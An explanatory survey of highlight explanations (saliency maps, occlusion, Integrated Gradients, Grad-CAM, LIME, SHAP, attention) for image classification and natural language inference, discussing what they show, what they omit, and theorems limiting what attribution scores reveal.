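# Highlight explanations for image classification and natural language inference: what they show and what they leave out

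## What a highlight explanation is and how it is computed

A highlight explanation marks the parts of an input that mattered to a machine-learning model's output. On a photograph it is usually a coloured overlay, with warm colours on the parts that mattered much and cool colours on those that mattered little. On a text it consists of marked words or phrases. Researchers developed highlights because the most accurate classifiers of images and text are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. A highlight shows which parts of the input the output depended on, but not what information the model took from them or how it processed that information. The value of highlights depends largely on how much that omission matters.

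Terms for highlights vary between fields. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) defines highlights on text as subsets of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that explain a prediction. Many papers call these "rationales", a word that Wiegreffe and Marasović avoid because it implies human-like intent. A highlight on an image is usually called a saliency map or heatmap.

### Two tasks and two examples

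In image classification, a model assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical model, a convolutional network, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image in successive layers and outputs a probability for each class. The first running example is a photograph of a dog. The model outputs "dog", and the highlight covers the dog's head.

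In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The standard labels for these cases are entailment, contradiction and neutral. In the second running example, the premise is "A man is sleeping on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A man is running". The model outputs "contradiction", and the highlight marks "sleeping" and "running".

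Both highlights fall where most people would have put them. That is a fact about people as much as about the models.

### Occlusion

Nearly every highlight begins as a list of attribution scores, one number for each pixel, patch or word. If f(x) is the model's output on the input x, such as the probability of "dog", an attribution method takes f and x and returns the scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this problem has no unique answer because there are as many unknown scores as input parts, but only one prediction to divide among them. Each method therefore adds its own assumptions.

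Occlusion is the simplest. Cover one part of the input, run the model again, and record the fall in the output:

score(p) = f(x) − f(x with part p replaced by a neutral filler)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs in this way. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In the dog photograph above, a highlight on the head would mean that covering the head lowered the label's probability the most.

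The same procedure works on words. The probabilities in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic; they do not come from any model.

| Words masked | Probability of "contradiction" | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.94 | |
| "running" | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| "sleeping" | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| "man" in the hypothesis | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| "bench" | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| "sleeping" and "running" together | 0.12 | 0.82 |

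"Running" and "sleeping" have by far the highest scores. "Bench" has a slightly negative score because masking it made the model a little more confident. The scores for "running" and "sleeping" add up to 1.19, but masking both words lowers the probability by only 0.82. The contradiction depends on both words, so masking either one removes most of it, and each word's score includes nearly the full drop.

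The filler can also make the altered image look unlike anything in the training data, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The output may then fall because the image is unusual rather than because the covered part was important.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input number changed by a very small amount. The saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) rests on this quantity:

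score(i) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A colour pixel consists of three numbers, each with its own gradient, and the method keeps the largest absolute value of the three gradients. For text, the method takes the gradient with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model. The method needs little computation because one backward pass through the network produces every score.

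Its weakness is that a decisive input can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the only input receives no credit. Similarly, when a classifier already gives "dog" a probability near 1, small changes to the dog's head can leave the output unchanged, even though the head produced it.

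Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images they suggest a black picture, and for text an embedding of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to this change, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

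The scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, with a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the same prediction with different starting points.

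Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its kind that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four repaired versions, each of which holds within a stated class of methods.

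### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, do not score pixels at all. They work at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of feature maps. Each map Aₖ is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned filter responded at each position in the image. The method proceeds in two steps:

αₖ = the average, over all positions, of ∂f/∂Aₖ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

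The first step gives each feature map a weight for the class in question. The second adds up the weighted maps and sets every negative value in the sum to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues want only the regions that support the class. The result depends on the class, whereas older gradient pictures hardly changed from one class to another. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the cat when the class is "tiger cat" and the dog when the class is "boxer".

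In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the grid measures 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across in a photograph 224 pixels wide. They concede that a map this coarse can locate the cat but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiply the map by a more detailed gradient image, which brings out the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

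### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the input into units: words for text, and patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("super-pixels") for images. It then produces many variants of the input with random units switched off, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model's outputs on those variants:

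choose weights w to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w·z)², with at most K weights different from zero

Here z records which units are present, and π(z) gives more influence to variants close to the original. The weights are the scores. The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of units rules out some explanations. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

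Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the parts of the input. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present, and let d be the number of parts. The score of part i is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added:

score(i) = Σ over sets S without i of |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

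The invented NLI numbers show the difference from occlusion. Here "sleeping" and "running" are the only players, and the other words stay in place. Adding "sleeping" first raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.31, a gain of 0.19. Adding it second raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.94, a gain of 0.56. Its score is the average of the two gains, 0.375. The same calculation for "running" gives 0.445. The two scores sum to 0.82, which is exactly the joint effect, whereas occlusion counted part of that effect twice.

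*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this formula. The paper showed that LIME and several other methods all explain an output as a sum of separate contributions, and that only Shapley values do this while meeting all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent parts score zero, and a part's score does not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. It also gave a choice of π that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

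The proof does not define what it means for part of the input to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known parts, then approximate it because most models cannot process an input with missing parts. The eleven words of the NLI example already allow 2,048 combinations, so practical versions evaluate only a sample of them to reduce computation.

Two respectable methods can also give different explanations of the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while a Shapley calculation splits it equally. They consider preferring either answer somewhat subjective.

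### Attention weights

Many language models contain a component called attention, which computes for each word how heavily to draw on every other word. These weights exist already as a by-product of the prediction, so they offer a highlight at almost no cost. Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, turned them into NLI highlights with a cut-off τ:

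highlight = all words i with tanh(aᵢ) ≥ τ, where aᵢ is the attention weight

This method took 0.01 seconds per sentence pair, while LIME took 64 seconds on the same model. But it agreed much less than LIME did with the words that people had marked as essential. On premises, it scored about 20 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed words and wrongly highlighted ones, while LIME scored about 54.

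Poor agreement with people does not prove that attention misrepresents the model. A more direct objection, which Sarpong and Commey review, is that researchers have found quite different attention patterns that produce nearly the same predictions. If several patterns can produce nearly the same output, the pattern that occurs is weak evidence of what the output depended on.

### From scores to a visible highlight

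The scores must then be turned into a highlight. For images, software usually maps the scores to a colour scale and lays the result over the photograph. For text, it commonly keeps the k highest-scoring words or every word above a threshold. To test whether Grad-CAM finds objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Ribeiro and colleagues showed at most ten patches with positive weight and greyed out the rest of the picture.

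Each of these steps discards information. With k = 2, the invented scores above yield the highlight "sleeping", "running", as in the running example. A reader cannot tell from it that "running" scored higher, that "man" contributed something, or that "bench" counted slightly against the label. The highlight also omits the filler or baseline used to compute the scores. A colour scale preserves more, but if the software rescales it for each image, the warmest red may stand for a large effect in one image and a tiny one in the next. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a heatmap is meaningful only alongside the assumptions that produced it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

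### Words, word pairs and span pairs

Single-word scores fall short in NLI because the label depends on a relation between two sentences. Thorne and colleagues suggested that NLI explanations should compare words in pairs. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) accordingly distinguishes three forms of text highlight.

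A single-word highlight gives each word its own score. The running example has seven words in the premise and four in the hypothesis, so it gets eleven scores. A word-pair highlight scores each combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word, which makes 28 scores, and would ideally rank the pair "sleeping" and "running" highest. A simple version of the pair score can be computed from the invented numbers. The probability is 0.12 when the model has neither word. Adding only "sleeping" raises it by 0.19, adding only "running" raises it by 0.26, and adding both raises it by 0.82. The 0.37 beyond the sum of the two separate increases comes from the combination, which single-word scores cannot show.

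A span-pair highlight links whole phrases, such as "sleeping on a bench" and "is running". To find these pairs, Sun and colleagues treat the word-pair scores as a network of links, apply an algorithm that detects tightly connected groups, and average the scores within each pair of phrases. Phrases are easier to read than isolated words, but a span-pair highlight still does not state how the two phrases are related. A link between "sleeping" and "running" looks the same whether the model treated them as opposites or just as two verbs.

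### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful.

A highlight can look sensible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose the dog classifier relies on the lawn behind the animal because most dogs in its training photographs stood on grass. A highlight on the lawn would be faithful but look wrong to most people, while a highlight on the head would look sensible and hide the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues found a harmless example. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method gave some credit to the leaf beneath it. A test that rewards only pixels inside a human-drawn box around the butterfly would have penalized this, even if the network did use the leaf.

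Researchers measure plausibility and faithfulness differently, which widens the gap between them. They usually measure plausibility by overlap with human highlights, which people make to justify the correct label, not to describe a model. To measure faithfulness, they change the model's input. A highlight is comprehensive if removing the highlighted words changes the prediction, and sufficient if those words alone preserve it. In the invented example, masking "sleeping" and "running" cuts the probability of contradiction to 0.12, so the highlight is comprehensive. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cautions that these are diagnostic tests, not direct observations, since cutting words also produces unnatural inputs. Select-then-predict models are designed to be faithful from the start, by giving only the highlighted text to the part that makes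 the prediction.

### What highlights are for

The best-established use of highlight explanations is debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words have nothing to do with religion, so a person could spot the flaw at once from a handful of highlights, but not from the accuracy figure.

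Highlights may also help someone dispute a decision. If the highlight on a rejected application falls on the applicant's postcode, the applicant has something specific to object to. The method must meet a higher standard for this use than for debugging, because a developer can check a suspicion against thousands of other cases, while the applicant has one highlight and no access to the model.

The third purpose is to help people decide whether to accept a model's advice. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then weigh the prediction against medical knowledge. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise hoped to establish "appropriate trust" in users. A faithful highlight serves this purpose only if the person also draws the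 right conclusion from it. A plausible but unfaithful highlight could lead people to accept advice they should reject.

### Language models that generate text

Researchers developed the methods above mainly for classifiers, which produce one label from a short list. Current language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has its own probability. An attribution method must therefore either score the input separately for every generated token or combine the results over the whole answer. Sun reports that researchers have adapted the main families of methods to these models and to outputs of many tokens.

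Gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals, which companies often keep private. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling can work from outputs alone, but they require running the model many times for each explanation. Sun and colleagues cited both constraints when they chose two comparatively small models, BERT and BART, for their comparison.

Highlights also have a new use with models that generate text, which is to show whether an answer drew on a document supplied with the question. Sun tested this in artificial settings and found that word highlights that scored well on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had used the document.

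## Evidence, mechanism and procedure: what a highlight does not say

Attribution methods compute their scores differently, but they all produce a set of marked parts. Even a perfectly faithful result, which marks exactly the words or patches the output depended on, does not show what the model did with them. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) provides terms for describing this gap.

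### Tan's three kinds of explanation

Tan examined datasets in which people explain why a text has its label, and sorted the explanations by the information they convey. Evidence is the relevant words or sentences in the input. A proximal mechanism explains, usually only in part, how the label follows from the text. A procedure is a step-by-step rule that someone could apply directly.

Tan uses a fact-checking example to show the difference between evidence and mechanism. The claim to check is that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One sentence of the source text introduces *No Way Out* as the debut album of the rapper Puff Daddy, and the next begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". These two sentences are the evidence. The mechanism is how they support the claim. "It" refers to *No Way Out* and the date modifies "released", so the claim follows. A reader given only the two sentences has to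 work out those links.

Tan's example of a procedure comes from the task of deciding whether two people in a news sentence are married. The sentence mentions "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the procedure is to check whether "and his wife" appears between the two names. A programmer could turn this into a working rule, which would be much harder with the account of the album. But the rule doesn't explain why those words indicate marriage. Tan cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who separates procedural knowledge from explanation on similar grounds, since people can operate a cash machine without understanding how it works.

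For a machine-learning model, the main question becomes what the model computed rather than why the label is right. A description of the procedure the model followed would answer most of that question.

Tan adapted these categories from *The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006), a psychological review that summarizes Aristotle's four kinds of cause. Proximal mechanisms correspond to the efficient cause, which is what brings a thing about. Procedures are related to the formal cause, the properties that make a thing what it is. Evidence corresponds to none of the four, because it contains no information about how it leads to the label. Tan therefore concludes that "evidence alone does not explain", and suggests calling highlights "evidence" rather than "explanations". Tan was writing about explanations by people, but the argument is about what the marked words contain, so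 it applies equally when software marks them.

### Two procedures behind one highlight

In the running NLI example, the highlight marks "sleeping" and "running". At least two procedures would fit. Both are invented here for illustration.

The verb table is a stored list of pairs of opposed verbs. The model compares every verb in the premise with every verb in the hypothesis and outputs "contradiction" if any pair is on the list. Otherwise it outputs "entailment" if the verbs match and "neutral" if they do not.

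The compatibility check identifies the person in the hypothesis, finds what that person is doing in the premise, and outputs "contradiction" if one person could not do what both sentences describe at the same time. When each sentence mentions only one man, the check treats them as the same man.

On the running example both procedures output "contradiction", and both stop doing so if someone masks either verb. Occlusion would mark "sleeping" and "running" in both cases, and both highlights would be faithful. Other inputs separate the procedures:

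| Premise | Hypothesis | Verb table | Compatibility check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is sleeping on a bench | A man is running | contradiction | contradiction |
| A man is sleeping; another man is running | The second man is running | contradiction | entailment |
| A man is sleeping on a bench | A man is juggling | neutral, if the list lacks this pair | contradiction |

The verb table gets the second and third rows wrong. A user who saw only the first row's highlight would have no warning of either error.

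A person could tell the procedures apart by comparing their highlights on further inputs, such as the one in the second row. There, the verb table's output depends on "sleeping", while the compatibility check's output depends on "another man is running". But to choose such an input, the person must first suspect something like a verb table, and the original highlight gives no reason to suspect it.

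People who agree on a label also reach it by different reasoning. *LITEX* (2025) studied this in e-SNLI, a collection of NLI sentence pairs with written explanations and highlighted words. For one pair, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. The study sorted such explanations into eight types of reasoning, two of which resemble the invented procedures. It classed "Tall and short are not the same" as a contrast between word meanings and "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as a logical conflict. Of 1,002 sentence pairs, 613 had explanations of more than one type. That figure includes pairs with differing highlights as well as identical ones, and it describes people, not models. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that there is one obvious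 way to reach an NLI label.

The same study tested whether highlights help to recover the reasoning. Large language models wrote explanations for sentence pairs whose label they already knew, and the researchers measured how similar these were in meaning to the human ones. GPT-4o scored 0.556 without help and 0.554 when it first had to pick out the words to highlight. With a description of the eight reasoning types and an example of each, it scored 0.608. Highlighting raised DeepSeek-v3's score slightly and lowered Llama 3.3's, while the reasoning types raised both. The worked examples may account for part of these gains, but naming the kind of reasoning clearly helped the models more than marking words did.

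### The dog's head

A word is at least a single, familiar item, whereas an image patch has many properties in the same place. If the highlight on the dog photograph covers the head, the model may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or its colour. Covering the head removes all three, so occlusion cannot show which of them the model used.

Altering one property of the photograph at a time could show which property the classifier relies on. A black-and-white copy removes the colour but keeps the ears and the texture. Digitally smoothing the fur removes the texture but keeps the outline and the colour. These tests change a property and leave the location alone, so a heatmap cannot display their results, because it can only vary how strongly it colours each location.

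In *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) separate three questions: where the relevant input lies, why the model gave this output, and how the model works inside. They find visual maps powerful for the "where" question, but say these maps lose crucial information, including the importance of colour. They also note that many tasks need only a quick check of a model's behaviour, and for those a map of locations may be enough.

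### Why this label and not another?

The question "Why did the model output 'husky'?" is incomplete unless it specifies an alternative to "husky". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why Dog?" Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu yet be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A map that highlights the fur is therefore easy to misread if it is shown without the question it is meant to answer.

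In NLI, the explanation for a label can change completely depending on which other label it is contrasted with. The highlight "sleeping", "running" reasonably explains why a pair is labelled "contradiction" rather than "entailment", because sleeping is not running. But the label is "contradiction" rather than "neutral" because both sentences are assumed to describe the same man at the same moment, and the highlight leaves out this decisive assumption. If the sentences described two men, both could be true.

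Marasović's university lecture *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability* gives a medical example. A model advises against admitting a patient to hospital whose notes record a strong headache, dementia and no earlier treatment for cardiovascular problems. All three facts may be part of the answer to "Why am I sent home?", but only the lack of cardiovascular problems answers "Why am I sent home rather than admitted?"

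Researchers can partly repair this omission by computing attribution scores for the difference between two outputs, such as the probability of "husky" minus the probability of "shih-tzu". Elisha and colleagues test these contrastive maps by blacking out the marked pixels in steps, from 10% to 90%, and tracking the gap between the two probabilities. A good contrastive map shows which areas of the image favour one breed over the other, but it does not show whether the fur or the eyes made the difference. Someone also has to choose the right alternative to compare against. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* reports a case where that choice may have been wrong. A symptom-checking app told users which symptoms separated their diagnosis, temporal arteritis, from migraine. Users understood this explanation less well than the corresponding one for migraine, and the researchers suspect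 that some were wondering about other serious conditions, such as a stroke.

The best-known example of a missing contrast is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they do not show why the network preferred the husky to the flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. If the maps for all classes coincide, the published one would look just as sensible for a model that is always wrong.

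This example does not hold for every method. Grad-CAM and *RISE* (2018), which masks random parts of an image, both produce a separate map for each class, so they can show a difference when two classes depend on different parts of the image. But if a photograph has a single prominent animal, evidence for "husky", "shih-tzu" and even "flute" may all come from the same region, and a class-specific method can then correctly return nearly the same map for each. Rudin's broader point still holds. A user can know where the relevant pixels are without knowing what the network does with them.

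### Direction and combination

A highlight often omits whether a marked part counted for the label or against it. A saliency map based on the absolute size of the gradient gives a pixel the same score whether brightening it would raise or lower the probability of "dog". LIME computes which label each feature makmore probable, but its image displays can leave out the patches that counted against the label (Fleisher 2022, *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*). This omission matters to someone disputing a decision. A rejected applicant who sees a highlighted postcode will naturally assume that it hurt the application, when it may have been the strongest point in its favour.

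Highlights also leave out how cues combine. Suppose the highlight on the dog photograph marked the tail as well as the head. The model might need both, or it might count the tail only when the head is visible. These two models would make different predictions for a dog whose head is behind a sofa, but their highlights could look the same. According to Rudin, one advantage of small, interpretable models is that people can see how the variables act jointly, not just one at a time. For text, highlighting word pairs recovers some of this information, but not the relation between the words. Mathematical proofs show that models that work differently can have equal attribution scores.

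### Absences and unstated knowledge

Some labels depend on what is missing, as in Tan's example of detecting personal attacks in online comments. A person can highlight the insult in an abusive comment, but the label "no personal attack" applies because there is no insult, so there are no particular words to highlight. Datasets for this task therefore include human highlights almost exclusively for abusive comments.

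The neutral label in NLI has the same difficulty. If the premise is "A man is sleeping on a bench" and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping on a bench in Paris", the right label is "neutral" because the premise does not mention a city. A highlight can mark "Paris" in the hypothesis, but it cannot mark the missing place name in the premise. *LITEX* found that human explanations that appeal to something the premise does not mention occurred mostly with the neutral label, and that the people who gave them highlighted very few words in the premises. Similarly, an image model might separate wolves from dogs partly by the lack of a collar. Occlusion could not test this cue because there is no collar to cover.

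Highlights also cannot show knowledge that the input leaves unstated. Marasović describes a question about a scene in which one person shows another a photograph of children. The expected answer is that the second person will say the children are cute, because people want to be polite. A highlight can mark the photograph but not the rule of politeness, which is not in the image. Likewise, a highlight can mark an absence only when the input states it, as the hospital notes do with "not previously treated".

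### The reply: every explanation is partial

Defenders of highlights can accept all of these omissions and deny that they are a fault, because ordinary explanations leave out far more than they include. In Lombrozo's example, people explain a forest fire by the lightning and leave out the oxygen, the hour and the day of the week, relying on the listener to know that lightning can start fires. Wilson and Keil (1998), in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, observe that most drivers can say little more about starting a car than that the key, battery and engine are connected. Even so, telling a new driver that the key sends energy from the battery to a starter motor gives real insight, and it helps when the car fails to start. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete too, because phenomena have more causes and conditions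 than anyone can list. Tan concedes the point for human explanations in general. The account of the album's release date, for example, never defines "year".

Fleisher develops this reply into a defence of attribution methods, with LIME as the main case. Rudin had argued that no explanation of a complex model can be entirely faithful, because an entirely faithful one would simply be the model. Fleisher accepts this but argues that such explanations can still provide understanding. Understanding comes in degrees, and on Fleisher's account an explanation only has to give its audience causal information they can use. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Similarly, LIME revealed that a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer who knows this can predict that the classifier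 will mislabel a husky in snow, and can collect better training photographs. By this standard the highlight did explain something, regardless of how Tan's typology classifies it.

This reply defeats the claim that highlights explain nothing, but it works less well for the dog's head than for the snow. The explanation of the forest fire succeeds because listeners already have roughly correct beliefs about lightning. Few people have correct beliefs about how a neural network gets from a dog's head to the word "dog", so they are likely to fill the gap with what they know about how people recognise dogs. Lombrozo writes that explanations usefully narrow the possibilities when they are built on true beliefs, but can perpetuate error when the beliefs are false. People may also read intentions into the marked words, as if someone had selected them to make a case.

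### When incompleteness becomes a fault

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to separate useful simplifications from deceptive ones. The London Tube map misrepresents the tunnels but serves passengers well. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution was built on the assumption that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The two cases differ in whether the simplification suits its purpose, keeps what made the difference to the result, and leaves users aware of its limits.

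Sullivan expresses one version of the difference-making condition as a rule:

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y contained in I

Here b is the model, X is the full input and I is the set of parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The decision must stay the same whichever of those parts are removed. For the NLI highlight, the model must still predict "contradiction" when "bench", "man" or any other combination of unmarked words is deleted. This is stricter than the usual sufficiency test, which removes all the unmarked words at once. Sullivan doubts that LIME and SHAP reliably meet this condition, since other researchers have built models for which both methods miss the most important feature. Even a highlight that met it would not identify the model's procedure, because the verb table and the compatibility check could both satisfy the condition on this input.

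Users can also mistake a partial explanation for a complete one. In an experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and then lowered their ratings. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may overestimate their understanding even more when they believe a source has given them a deep explanation but it is shallow. A highlight on a dog's head could have this effect, though only experiments with users can establish whether it does. A shallow answer can still be enough for some purposes. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*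 points out, a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may just want to connect a phone.

Whether users need what a highlight leaves out depends on the questions they have to answer. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* offers a rough measure of understanding based on the number and variety of what-if questions a person can answer. A faithful highlight helps with some of these. It lets a developer predict what happens if someone covers the dog's head or deletes "sleeping", and it can expose a cue, such as snow, that is wrong wherever it appears. It does not let the developer predict what happens if the photograph is black and white, or if a second man is the one running. Those predictions require knowing the property or the procedure the model used. A developer checking for snowy backgrounds can do without that information, but someone deciding whether to use the same classifier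 on black-and-white footage from a night camera needs it. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the step-by-step accounts that language models now write can supply it.

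## What mathematics shows about attribution scores

The verb table and the compatibility check could have the same highlight because a highlight shows only which words mattered. Attribution scores also assign an amount to each word, but several proofs show that models with different behavior can still receive identical scores.

### Three models with the same scores

Suppose a text contains two phrases, A and B, and each is either present (1) or removed (0). Three models turn these two numbers into an output. The AND model outputs 1 only if both phrases are present, the OR model outputs 1 if at least one is present, and the third model outputs the average of the two numbers.

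| Phrases present | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the text with both phrases, the Shapley value of A is the average of its gains when added first and when added second.

AND: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5

OR: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

Average: ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

B plays the same role as A, so it also scores 0.5 in every model. Removing one phrase halves the average model's output, but it drops the AND model's output to 0 and leaves the OR model's at 1. A reader who saw these scores might expect the output to halve in all three models.

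Any method whose scores add up to the full change in output, and which treats interchangeable parts alike, shares this fault with Shapley values because it must give each phrase 0.5. Occlusion scores do not add up this way, and they distinguish the models, with scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. But occlusion gives both phrases zero in the OR model, although removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

Longer inputs make the compression more severe. The eleven words of the NLI example allow 2,048 combinations, each with its own output, and an attribution method reduces these outputs to eleven numbers. Many changes to the model therefore leave every score unchanged. A natural use of the scores is to find the order in which adding parts raises the output fastest. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that Shapley values do not determine this order. With three or more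 parts, the possible orders fall into at least two groups, and any model can be altered to move its best order into any chosen group without changing its Shapley values.

### The theorem on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general result about what scores reveal. They write of "features", the usual word for input parts of any kind, including pixels, words and the columns of a table. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

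- Completeness: as in Integrated Gradients, the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are many baseline inputs.
- Linearity: when models add together, their scores add too. In a model that sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's score then comes from its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know something about the model near one input, for example whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output. The user sees the scores and answers yes or no by any rule they like. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct yes, and specificity the probability of a correct no, each taken for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity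 1 − p. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores can beat this total:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The result rests on two assumptions, neither of them demanding. First, the class of models must be rich enough to include models that behave the same near an input but differently further away. Piecewise linear functions meet this condition, and neural networks easily do. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Standard practice meets this condition, since a black baseline image is far from a slightly altered photograph of a dog.

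An invented example with a single feature shows why the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. One model outputs x itself. The other rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But a small increase in x raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second, so a user who infers the direction of the change from the score will be wrong about one of them. Linearity allows the same construction to work within a model that has many features.

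The ordinary gradient at x = 1 is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so the user can correctly answer the question from it. The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. A saliency map that keeps only the gradient's absolute value would omit the sign, which the user needs to answer the question.

### Worst cases and trained models

Defenders of attribution can reply that a single awkward model is enough to reduce the guaranteed performance to guessing. The proof shows that such models exist in the class, but it cannot show how often training produces them. A network whose output rises steadily from the black image to the photograph would not cause this problem.

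Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained neural networks, in which complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing. The problem can therefore arise in models that weren't designed as counterexamples, but the experiments don't show how often it occurs in image classifiers or NLI models in general.

Linear models escape the theorem altogether. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, then a complete and linear method gives feature i this score:

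score(i) = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Dividing by the distance from the baseline recovers the weight wᵢ, and the weights predict the effect of every possible change.

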